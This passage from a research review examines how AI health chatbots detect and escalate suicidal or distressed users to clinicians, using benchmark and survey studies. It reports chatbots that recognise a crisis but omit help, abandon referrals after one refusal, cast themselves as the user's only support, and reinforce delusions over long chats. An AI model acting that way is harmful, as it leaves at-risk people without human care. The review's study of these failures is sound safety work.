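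Calculations like these usually assume that clinicians behave normally when the AI leaves a case to them. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a study of triage, simulated the clinicians' decisions altogether. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat written cases of acute respiratory failure. After three cases without AI, half of the clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. For those predictions, the results were:

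| | No AI | Prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed ones as when they saw the wrong prediction. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 among those who had, so practice may help. A nurse who receives a conversation with no explanation might be falsely reassured in the same way, and a message explaining what triggered the handover would probably be safer.

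### When clinicians' time is limited

If the invented clinic has 100 clinician hours instead of 378, it can review only 300 of the 1,134 alerts. Choosing them at random would reach about 36 of the 135 true cases. Asking the clarifying question first reduces the escalations to 228, which take 76 hours to review and include 128 of the true cases. When staff are short, asking first can therefore help the clinic reach more true cases, even though the question screens out seven of them.

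The clinic can also rank its alerts by urgency and probability and start at the top, which in effect raises the threshold until the reviews fit the available staff hours. Each review now takes 20 minutes and also keeps staff from spending that time on someone else, so C_FP is higher than it would be with enough staff.

A fixed threshold also doesn't account for who is on duty or how tired they are. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts whose availability and skills change, for example with clinicians' shifts and workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses mammogram data in which radiologists' sensitivity fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. A lower threshold can therefore backfire if the extra alerts tire the people who read them.

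If software adjusts the threshold to the workload, a patient who writes on a busy night is less likely to get help than one who writes the same words on a quiet morning. The clinic should set a maximum threshold in advance and call in another clinician when the staff on shift can't handle all the alerts above it.

### The harm of needless escalation

A man who mentions his daughter's driving and then gets a call from a stranger asking about suicide may be frightened. He may wonder what his medical record now says about him, and next time write only about the pain. Areias and colleagues warn that needless escalation may disrupt support, damage the therapeutic relationship and lead people to disengage, but they used simulated patients, so they couldn't measure how often this happens.

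Discouraging disclosure also makes later cases harder to detect. Let d be the probability that a needless escalation causes a missed case later. The threshold calculation should then use C_FP + d × C_FN in place of C_FP. If C_FN is 50 times C_FP, a d of 1% raises the threshold from 2% to 2.9%, and a d of 5% raises it to 6.5%. For most people d is probably far below 1%, since they will never be in danger. It may be higher among people a detector wrongly flags, because many of them are ill, lonely or grieving, and some will be at risk next year. A clinic could look for the effect by checking whether patients who have had a false alarm write less about their feelings afterwards than similar patients who haven't.

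Much of the harm also depends on the type of escalation, so each type needs its own threshold. Suppose that sending emergency services to someone's home needlessly is as bad as 20 needless phone calls. If the only alternative were to do nothing, the threshold for sending them would be 20/(20 + 50), or 29%, compared with 2% for the call. If a needless question does a thousandth of the harm of a missed case, the threshold for asking it is 0.1%, which is below the base rate in the example. The assistant should therefore ask everyone, as clinics that screen all their patients already do.

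### Costs that differ between patients

A single threshold doesn't account for differences in how much harm escalation could do to each patient. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the right threshold depends on how ill the patient is and on how much weight clinicians and informed patients give to the risks. A phone call would do little harm to the man with cancer, who has already asked for an appointment, but it could be dangerous for a woman whose husband answers her phone, whether or not she is a true case.

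The harm from a wrong decision may also be linked to the probability that the patient is at risk, a complication that *The threshold model revisited* considers for treatment decisions. A patient who was once admitted to a psychiatric hospital against her will may be more likely than average to be at risk, and also more likely to stop talking after a false alarm. Her higher risk would favour a low threshold, but the chance that she stops talking would count against it. It may be better to change how the AI escalates than to change the threshold, for instance by having a nurse she knows message her first. Patients can say in advance how they would like a clinic to contact them.

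Letting software set each patient's threshold from personal data would be risky. If calls to people in poor neighbourhoods often went unanswered, the software might rate escalation as less useful for them and raise their threshold. A clinic should limit itself to a few adjustments that clinicians have written down and can defend.

Who sets the ratio also matters. A company pays for the clinicians' hours, while the patient is harmed when a case is missed, so the company has a reason to set the threshold too high. Fear of lawsuits may push it the other way, towards giving a crisis number to anyone who sounds sad. If companies published the ratio they use, outsiders could at least argue about it.

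### Duties that don't depend on a probability

A patient who asks for a nurse should get one, even if the model estimates only a 0.1% chance that the patient needs one. A probability also shouldn't determine whether a human takes part in decisions that somebody must answer for, such as stopping chemotherapy or finding that a patient lacks capacity.

It is more sensible to let these duties determine what happens once a patient has asked for a nurse, and to use probability only to judge whether he has asked, than to fit the duties into the formula by making C_FN infinite. "Is anyone there?", for example, might be a request for a nurse or a complaint about a slow reply. An infinite C_FN would lower the threshold to zero, and the assistant would have to escalate every conversation, because there is always some chance that it contains such a request.

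A clinic can avoid most of this guesswork by giving patients a button marked "talk to a person" and having the booking system notify the oncologist whenever someone cancels chemotherapy. Responding to these requests and notifications takes up the same clinician hours as the alerts, so the clinic should set aside time for them first and set its threshold based on the hours that remain.

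## What chatbots do after they recognise a crisis

A risk score above the threshold helps a patient only once the assistant acts on it. If the man with cancer admits that he sometimes wishes he were dead, the assistant has to reply within seconds, usually before any clinician has seen his message, and its wording may affect whether he agrees to talk to one. If he refuses, the assistant has to urge him again, drop the subject or end the conversation. Earlier tests of detection suggested that chatbots notice a risk more reliably than they ask about it. Several studies from the second half of 2026 look at what chatbots do after they notice one.

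### Scoring a crisis reply

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scored 25 recent models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. It comes from Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in almost all the others.

Each conversation has its own checklist of about ten criteria. A language model drafted most of the checklists, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of its criteria and added 1,731 of their own. They gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20 according to its importance in that conversation. Three language models vote on whether the chatbot's final reply meets each criterion, and the score is the combined weight of the criteria it meets as a percentage of the total weight. For example, a reply that meets criteria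 with weights of 18 and 12 but misses one with a weight of 10 scores 75% (30/40).

The median model scored 71.4%, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. Replies that clinicians had written or revised scored 98.7%, but those clinicians could see the checklist. Their score shows that a reply can meet the criteria, but not how well a clinician would do without seeing them. The criteria fall into seven dimensions:

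| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model in this dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid lecturing or shaming | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Respond with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate, with practical steps to reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| State that it isn't a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

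Models do well on criteria they can meet by avoiding certain behaviours, such as making harmful suggestions or lecturing. A bland, friendly reply can meet these criteria, but it may do nothing to calm the person down. Several models met more than 85% of the criteria for compassion but less than half of those for de-escalation. Greater urgency made little difference to average scores, which were 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was already acting on it.

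The bottom row, on disclaimers, is the least worrying. Nearly every checklist requires a disclaimer, largely because the instructions for drafting the checklists called for one, and a person in crisis may need other things more. But one model met 84.6% of these criteria, so the others could presumably do so if their developers wanted them to.

It is less clear whether the overall score measures good care. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply, compared with 320 for the typical model, and longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion. Adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. This adjustment may be too harsh, since a crisis number and a safety plan take up space, but someone in acute distress may not read 747 words. Replies that clinicians said they would send met 66.5% of the criteria by the clinicians' own count, and those they wouldn't send met 58.2%.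 The clinicians also hardly agreed with one another about which replies to send.

Meta made the three top-ranked models and bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, which is a reason for caution about the ranking. However, a second panel of judges, none of them from Meta, put the models in almost the same order. The difference between restraint and action doesn't depend on which company ranked first.

### Missing a step and offering no help

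Rein and colleagues also measured the recognition-action gap, which is how often a chatbot recognises a crisis but omits at least one resource action that the clinician had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. They counted a crisis as recognised if the final reply met every criterion for recognising the distress. This happened in 36,337 conversations, and the reply omitted a specified action in 12,824 of them (35.3%). The gap was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

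A reply can miss one of these actions and still send the person to someone who can help. The researchers therefore took 200 of the 12,824 conversations at random and looked for any encouragement to contact a crisis line, emergency services, a professional or a trusted person. A language model did the first pass, and they checked its quotations against the transcripts. In 18% of the sample the final reply contained no such encouragement, and in 5.5% no earlier reply did either. If the sample is typical, 1,000 recognised crises would divide roughly like this:

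| Outcome | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Final reply took every specified resource action | 645 |
| Final reply missed at least one, but pointed to human help | 290 |
| Only an earlier reply pointed to human help | 45 |
| No reply pointed to human help | 20 |

The last figure could be anywhere from 11 to 34 because the sample was small. It is also far below the publicised figure of 35%. Nix (2026) wrote in TIME, in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* reported on that article and said the chatbots failed in 35% of test dialogues. The 35% is a share of recognised crises rather than of all dialogues, and in most of those conversations the chatbot did direct the person to some kind of help.

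The gap still matters because much of the help was generic, when the clinician had asked for a specific service or safety step. The final reply named a crisis line or emergency service in only 58.5% of the sampled conversations, and in 8% nothing the chatbot offered was adequate to the risk. The table also excludes the conversations, about a third of the total, in which the model missed at least one criterion for recognising the distress. Some of those replies were probably worse. In others the chatbot may have acted on the danger without naming it, and clinicians disagreed about whether that counts as recognition.

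### Why models leave steps out

A model might leave out a step because it can't identify which replies include it, or because it doesn't rate those replies higher. To separate these explanations, Rein and colleagues showed 22 models one of their own inadequate replies next to a reply that met the missing criterion, and asked which was better. They then revealed the criterion and asked which reply met it. For 85.0% of the missed criteria by weight, the models hadn't picked the right reply as better but could identify it once given the criterion. They failed to tell the replies apart for only 4.1%.

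The models often defended the omission, most of all for crisis resources (39.4% of their explanations). They may sometimes have been right, since a list of phone numbers can be out of place. Style also explained some of the preference. Models chose the alternative 34.0% of the time when it was another model's reply, compared with 10.4% when it was the clinician's.

This is fairly good news for a clinic, because it can write down the steps it wants. A separate model could check each crisis reply against that list before the patient sees it, and send it back for rewriting if a step is missing. The rewritten reply would need checking too, because in one experiment only 53.2% of new replies met the criterion, even though the models had named the missing behaviour themselves and were given their own explanation when asked to try again.

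### When the user says no

The users in *DistressBench* follow a fixed script, so they can't react to a referral. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with a user who refuses every referral. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each began with a disclosure of passive ideation, active ideation or intent. Whenever the chatbot recommended a person or service outside the conversation, the user declined, for example with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". This continued until a reply contained no recommendation or the user had refused ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

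The 17 chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it when the user refused. Nepal and colleagues measured persistence as the number of refusals after which a chatbot was still recommending help. It averaged 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, but 27.4% of all conversations still contained a recommendation after the tenth.

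More persistence in recommending help isn't necessarily better. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The four Claude models rarely repeated their recommendation, but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing. GPT-5.6 Luna did both, recommending help through 8.17 refusals on average and asking about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the change of subject.

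Chatbots urged the user to get help in 8,818 replies, but asked what stood in the way in only 173 (2.0%) of them. People may refuse to call a crisis line because they waited on hold last time, fear that someone will call the police, or share a room with someone who would overhear. Repeating the number solves none of these problems. Programmes that train the public to help suicidal people teach trainees to ask about such obstacles and help remove them.

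The measure of persistence, however, stops at the first reply without a recommendation. A chatbot that responds to "no thanks" by asking what puts the user off can therefore score zero, even if it would have returned to the crisis line two replies later. A good counsellor might also ask about the user's reluctance before recommending the line again. Similarly, the 2.0% covers only replies that urged outside help, so it leaves out any that asked about obstacles without urging it.

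Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17). After one refusal, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The message also included a question about safety, but an outage or a usage limit could break its promise to stay. A user who has just called the chatbot the only one he can talk to may also hear the promise as agreement.

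The severity of the disclosure made surprisingly little difference to how long chatbots persisted. They kept repeating their recommendation through 1.26 more refusals when users disclosed intent than when they disclosed passive ideation. But when users disclosed intent, the odds that chatbots would repeat the recommendation after the conversation had moved on to history were about ten times as high. Letting the subject rest and returning to it if the danger is serious is reasonable, provided the user is still in the conversation.

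In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines, fell slightly in the Gemini line, and was already close to zero in both Claude lines. Transluce's tests found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis. The two findings are compatible, because a model can improve its first response and still give way sooner when the user objects. The drop in persistence also doesn't show that the newer versions are worse overall. Their developers may have wanted fewer repetitive crisis messages, but the audit can't show why the behaviour changed.

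The scripted user limits all of these results. It has no age, history or circumstances, gives the same refusals every time, and never hesitates, explains or changes its mind. A real person might explain that she tried a helpline and felt worse, which would give the chatbot an obstacle to discuss, so chatbots may ask about obstacles more often in real conversations. The researchers also tested the models through the API instead of the consumer apps, and only one person checked the language model's coding of the replies. The audit is good evidence that chatbots differ, but weaker evidence of how any of them would respond to a particular patient.

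### What people at risk want

A survey suggests why real people refuse. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults who had recently had mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry anyone. Only 30.7% said they couldn't afford professional help, and 71.3% were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication. So when the man with cancer writes that he doesn't want to be a burden, he may also be explaining why he is telling a chatbot instead of a person.

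Another 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that going into hospital would leave nobody to watch their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. A helpline number doesn't help with that, but a clinician who knew about it might be able to arrange care for him.

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who is thinking about suicide and partly wants to act. Three of the replies offered crisis resources or a human, and three kept the person talking or tailored the response. For each participant, the researchers took the average rank of the engaging replies and subtracted that of the others. The result can run from −3 to +3, and a positive score means that the participant preferred resources or a handover:

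| Participants | Average score |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more risk markers | +0.07 |

People at higher risk were therefore less keen on escalation, but a score of +0.07 means they were about evenly balanced, not opposed to it. Across the whole sample, the favourite reply acknowledged the person's feelings and then gave standard crisis resources. Participants were split on connecting the user to a human immediately, with 21.8% ranking it first and 24.8% ranking it last. The near-zero average among those at highest risk could hide a similar split.

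Participants were also judging a hypothetical case, and they may want something different during a real crisis. Everyone in the sample already used AI for support, which left out people who go straight to a friend or a doctor, so the survey may understate how much suicidal people in general would welcome a human.

Reluctance to accept help can be part of the illness, so it seems wrong for chatbots to escalate less often for the people at greatest risk. People with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help, and someone who believes he is a burden will probably see a nurse's call as another imposition. A clinic that accepted every such refusal would give the least help to the people in most danger.

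Dismissing the reluctance as a symptom would be equally wrong. Some people at high risk have been through crisis care before and may know from experience what it does badly. In the threshold formula, an unwanted handover may also lower q, the share of true cases that a clinician manages to help, and raise d, the chance that a needless escalation causes a missed case later. A clinic that only lowered its threshold could therefore gain less than it expects among these patients. Making the handover more acceptable would probably help more.

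The patient should therefore have a say mostly in how the handover happens, and should be able to refuse it only when the danger is low. If he has passive suicidal ideation but no intent, the assistant can let him choose whether a nurse he already knows calls or messages him, and whether she does so tonight or tomorrow morning. If he says that he intends to act, the clinic should contact him even if he objects, and the assistant should tell him so. Survey participants valued honesty about uncertainty and limitations most (4.46 out of 5), followed by openness about the limits of privacy (4.34), while warmth scored 3.99. Many of them might prefer a plain explanation of what will happen next over more kind words.

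### How long conversations can deepen harm

If the user refuses help and the chatbot keeps talking, the longer conversation carries its own risks. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues studied these with a test called SIM-VAIL in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026). A language model played 30 users, each combining one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or relying on the chatbot emotionally. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Another model rated each reply for concerning behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10.

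Ratings rose as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. The researchers attribute this to ordinary supportive behaviour, which can make a particular illness worse. Telling a man that his feelings make sense is kind when he is upset about a row with his brother, but it may strengthen his belief if he thinks his brother is tracking him through the radiators. He may then return with a stronger version of the belief, which the chatbot also supports.

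A chatbot that stays in a difficult conversation may also be able to improve it. Weilnhammer and colleagues took the first reply in each conversation that scored 7 or more on a ten-point scale of concern, replaced it with a calmer one, and let the conversation continue. The next reply was less concerning than in the original version, and the difference was still there five turns later. It was apparently small, at about 0.4 points, but it came from changing a single message.

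The researchers had told the simulated users to provoke failures, so part of the rise in ratings probably came from users pushing harder as they went on. The chatbots date from 2024 and 2025, and newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. The clinicians who checked the ratings agreed only moderately with one another.

*DelusionEval* avoids the problem of the pushy user by replaying real transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The tested model receives the conversation up to a certain message and writes the next reply. The researchers can add older messages from the same conversation without changing the recent ones. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when the user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

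The comparison is imperfect because only long conversations have 350 earlier messages, and people who write that much may differ from the rest. Older models, mostly GPT-4o, had also written the chatbot's side of the transcripts, so the tested model had to continue from replies it might never have produced. But a separate analysis that accounted for how often the same behaviour had appeared in earlier replies still found that every additional 100 messages lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four percentage points. The summary of *DelusionEval* adds that replays leave out features such as memory across conversations, so rates in some real chatbots could be higher.

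In *DistressBench*, too, models scored lower in conversations with several turns than in single exchanges (68.5% against 74.2%). Most of the longer conversations had only three user messages, so the gap is little evidence of how length affects performance, and the longer cases may have been harder to begin with.

### Ending the conversation, staying, or dropping the subject

Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, argues that in conversations about mental health, chatbots should aim to hand users over to human care quickly instead of keeping them engaged. In its tests, safeguards weakened as chats went on, and chatbots kept ending their replies with questions that invited the user to continue. In the survey, participants with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit from AI as the others, but more reliance on it and more harmful behaviour by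 it. Continuing the conversation may therefore be riskiest for the people who rely on chatbots most.

This is a strong argument for bringing in a human quickly, but it justifies ending the conversation only once a human has taken over. A clinic's assistant can withdraw when a nurse has joined the chat. A general chatbot usually has no human to bring in, so if it ends the conversation, the user is left with a phone number he may already have refused to call. He may take the ending as a rejection, or open another chatbot with weaker safeguards. While he is still writing, the assistant can at least ask whether he is safe.

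The worst way for a chatbot to stop is to send an empty reply. One model in *DistressBench*, Claude Fable 5, returned an empty final reply in up to 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a filter. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the developer or the service they used to access the model had applied it. The filter blocked 34.2% of attempts involving escalating distress, but only 0.8% of those involving suicide planning. A test that treats every refusal as safe would have counted the empty replies as successes. The next version, Fable 5.1, returned far fewer (1.7%).

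A chatbot can also stop helping with one thing and continue the conversation. If a user in a manic episode wants help with a plan to spend his savings tonight, the chatbot can decline and still talk with him about how little he has slept. If a user has delusions about secret messages, it can stop decoding them and ask whom he trusts. This removes much of what made the SIM-VAIL conversations worse, and the person still has something to talk to.

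*DelusionEval* suggests another possibility. If a long conversation history makes replies worse, a developer could pass a confirmed crisis to a fresh copy of the model, which would see only the latest messages and a short summary of the danger. The user would stay in the same conversation, but older messages would have less influence on the reply. The idea needs testing, since the summary might omit an important remark.

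There is also a case for continuing the conversation without mentioning help again. If the chatbot keeps repeating a recommendation the user has already turned down, he may leave or stop being honest. Dropping the subject for a few replies can be good practice, especially if the chatbot uses them to find out why he refused. It is hard to defend as a permanent policy, because the chatbot gradually becomes his main source of support and nobody who could reach him in person knows that he is in danger.

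The remaining option, staying in the conversation while urging the person to get help, seems the best default, but the chatbot shouldn't keep repeating the same phone number. After a refusal, it could accept that the person doesn't want to call now, ask what puts them off, and suggest something easier, such as a text service or help with writing two lines to a friend. In the survey, people whose chatbots had suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted. The chatbot should ask about safety again, and return to the recommendation if the danger grows or the person is about to leave. It should also not promise that it will always be there.

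The case for this rests on an analogy with how people learn to help one another. As Nepal and colleagues point out, nobody has yet tested which way of continuing makes users more likely to seek help. A trial could randomly assign consenting users, after a first refusal, to receive either a renewed recommendation or a question about what stood in the way. Clinicians would follow the conversations and could step in, and both groups would have a route to help throughout. A week later, researchers would ask everyone whether they had spoken to someone.

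Suppose the man with cancer tells the assistant that he sometimes wishes he were dead but would never act on it, and that he doesn't want a nurse to ring because his daughter "has enough to deal with". He seems to assume that the nurse would call her. If the clinic's policy is to speak to the patient alone, the assistant can tell him so and ask whether he would prefer to hear from the nurse before his daughter arrives or after she has gone home. If he still says no, the assistant should tell him that a nurse will read what he has written today and may ring anyway. It can then go back to asking about his pain, which is what he came for and may be part of why he wishes he were dead.

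## The handover and the clinician who receives it

The assistant has told the man with cancer that a nurse will read what he wrote and may ring him. Whether this helps him depends on who is on duty, what information she receives and how many other alerts she has had that day.

### The steps of a handover

The assistant should tell the patient about the handover before it tells anyone else. It should say who will read his words, why, and roughly when he will hear from them. If it can't promise a time, it should say so and tell him what to do if he feels worse in the meantime. A patient who first learns about the handover from a stranger's phone call may reasonably feel that the software informed on him.

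Next, the AI should ask for the patient's consent, but only to things the clinic will let him refuse. Asking "Is it all right if a nurse rings you?" is dishonest if she will ring anyway. He may still be able to choose the time of the call. Agreeing to a call doesn't mean agreeing that the nurse may talk to his daughter.

Then the system has to reach someone who can respond. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, offers clients an AI coach to talk to between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second model checks each message for danger. If it finds a serious risk, the software pauses the conversation, shows the number of the 988 crisis line and notifies the client's own therapist through an online portal. The therapist knows the client but may be asleep or with someone else, and until the therapist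 sees the alert, the client has only a phone number. Lyra Health, a rival company, immediately sends such cases to a care team that works around the clock, according to its *What AI With “Human-in-the-Loop” Means at Lyra* (2026). That team can respond sooner but may never have met the client. Neither company gives figures on how quickly a human makes contact. The best arrangement is probably for someone on duty to act at once and for the patient's own clinician to hear about it the same day.

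The nurse needs a note short enough to read before she dials:

> A 71-year-old man with advanced cancer has an urgent appointment tomorrow for pain that keeps him awake. When asked who helps at home, he wrote that his daughter comes every evening, and "I don't want to be a burden." When asked if he ever wishes he were dead, he answered, "Sometimes. I'd never do anything." He was not asked whether he has felt like this before. He would rather nobody rang but knows you may. He doesn't want his daughter told.

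Hospital staff already use fixed formats for this. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* mentions SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) and evidence that using it routinely improves safety. With I-PASS, a similar format for doctors changing shifts, the receiver also repeats the main points back. Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 that after nine hospitals introduced I-PASS with training, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Unlike those doctors, who could question each other, the nurse can't ask the software how the man sounded, so she should get the transcript with the note.

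The note should quote the patient because summaries leave things out. In one simulated case, g-AMIE, the version of Google's system that takes histories without giving advice, omitted a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen from its note and then rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A second model may not catch such an omission. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) report that language models acting as judges detected added or altered facts well but were little better than chance at telling an intact clinical note from one with a fact removed.

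The handover is complete only when the nurse has spoken to the man. An alert marked "read" shows only that somebody opened it. If nobody accepts the case within, say, 15 minutes, the system should alert the next person on a list. The clinic also has to decide in advance how often the nurse should call if he doesn't answer, and when she should send someone to his home.

### How many people follow up a referral

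Giving someone a phone number leaves the next step to the person who is struggling. In studies of US crisis lines by Gould and colleagues, about a third to a half of callers referred to mental health care had followed up the referral some weeks later. These people had already made one difficult call, so the share may be lower among people who only see a number in a chat. Referrals in physical health care have a similar problem. Patel and colleagues found in 2018 that only 35% of about 104,000 specialist referrals in a large US health system led to a documented, completed appointment, partly because many were never scheduled.

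There is hardly any evidence on whether people act on a chatbot's referral. The audit of Ash, for instance, didn't measure whether anyone used the crisis resources.

Contacting suicidal patients again after they go home seems to help. In a 2018 study by Stanley and colleagues, staff at some US veterans' emergency departments wrote a safety plan with suicidal patients and phoned them at least twice after they left. Over six months, 3.0% of these patients showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% at hospitals that gave usual care, and their odds of attending a mental health appointment were about twice as high. The hospitals weren't randomised, and the study can't separate the effect of the calls from that of the plan, but a phone call is cheap enough that a clinic needn't wait for better evidence.

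A warm handover ensures first contact but may not make patients more likely to attend the appointment that follows. Pace and colleagues found in 2018 that primary care patients whose doctor introduced them in person to a mental health worker were no more likely to attend their first appointment than patients who got an ordinary referral. Doctors may have been more likely to introduce patients they expected to miss the appointment, which would hide a benefit. A clinic should still book the next appointment during the call and check that the patient attended.

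The four main arrangements differ most in who has to act first:

| | Who acts first | Time to human contact | Clinician time | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | The patient | Whenever he calls, if he does | None for the clinic | Many people never follow up |
| Warm handover | The clinic | Minutes, if someone is on duty | One conversation per case, plus time on call | Secures first contact, but may not improve later attendance |
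| Delayed review | The reviewer | Hours or days | Minutes per conversation | Finds faults in the system, often too late for the patient |
| Live supervision | The supervisor | Seconds | The whole conversation | No safety stops in 100 chats, with no comparison group |

### Live supervision in the AMIE study

The best-documented example of live supervision is the AMIE study in Boston. Physicians watched its 100 urgent-care chats and stopped none of them for safety reasons, but with a sample of that size, the true rate of safety stops could still be up to about 3%.

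Without stopping the chat, supervisors gave three patients (about 3%) help that AMIE hadn't provided, speaking to them during the chat or at the end of it. They checked one patient's symptoms that might have indicated an emergency, told another when to seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE's claim that a third patient's past operation was still in the future.

The exclusion of mental health complaints is an important limitation because a clinic can't exclude people who book for one problem and then reveal another, and they are among the patients for whom escalation matters most. Of the 114 patients who began the study, two met an exclusion criterion only once they were chatting, one of them because of a mental health concern. In both cases, the reason for the appointment in the clinic's records didn't match what the patient wanted to discuss. Brodeur and colleagues left both patients out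 of the 100, as their protocol required.

Patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them less open. Fewer than half felt that the system would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. A patient could have kept quiet about something he was ashamed of, and the chat would still have looked safe.

Supervisors said in interviews that their role had become mostly observational. They stopped none of the 100 chats, so nobody knows how many distressed patients they would have noticed. Airport security has a similar problem, so some scanners test staff by adding images of weapons to pictures of real luggage. A clinic could likewise have actors hint at despair in some chats and measure how often the supervisor steps in.

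Live supervision saves no clinician time. A physician watched the whole chat and talked with the patient afterwards, and then a different clinician saw the patient at the appointment. Screen sharing also required a laptop or desktop computer, so people with only a phone couldn't take part.

The last step of the handover was unreliable too. The treating clinicians returned 60 surveys, and in 16 of them (27%) they said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. There were 98 appointments, so the share in which the clinician had read either could be anywhere from 45% to 84%. Staff had to email the transcripts because AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's records, and some clinicians disliked having to review the same patient twice. Better software would remove the need for emailing, but clinicians would still have to change how they prepare to avoid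 the double review.

### Leaving the advice to a reviewing physician

While g-AMIE chats with the patient, a separate model checks each reply and rewrites any that contains individual medical advice. The physician becomes involved only after the chat, when she receives the transcript, a structured note and a draft message to the patient. She can edit the note and the message, and then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

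Google tested this on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Two groups of clinicians took histories under the same rules, and experienced physicians reviewed everyone's work without knowing who had done it:

| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Warning symptoms covered | 64% | 40% | 52% |
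| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |
| Reviewer's decision rated favourably | 50% | 40% | 28% |

g-AMIE took the most thorough histories, but this way of working was unfamiliar to the clinicians, and they had no training for it. The last row is more relevant to oversight. Even in g-AMIE's cases, independent physicians approved of the reviewer's decision only half the time, mostly because they thought the reviewer had edited the notes badly.

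Reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. This is poor evidence that human sign-off makes the medical content safer, but it doesn't prove that the reviewers were useless. Many of their edits shortened the notes, and the reviewers and raters may have wanted different things from the notes. Reviewers also often added tests or a higher level of care.

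Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text did in an earlier study. The saving could be smaller compared with an ordinary appointment, because talking is usually faster than typing. Reviewers found the work mentally demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

For emotional matters, the delay is the main weakness. When an actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but said it couldn't discuss specific possibilities. This followed its rules, but a real patient might have gone to bed frightened. The reviewing physicians also complained that they had too few ways to escalate care or contact the patient directly. A clinic adopting this design should add a way for g-AMIE to call someone during the chat.

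The telehealth company Alan reduces the delay by having a general practitioner rate every reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. The practitioner can edit replies or take over the conversation. This could catch a clumsy answer while the patient is still there, but a doctor has to be available whenever patients are chatting.

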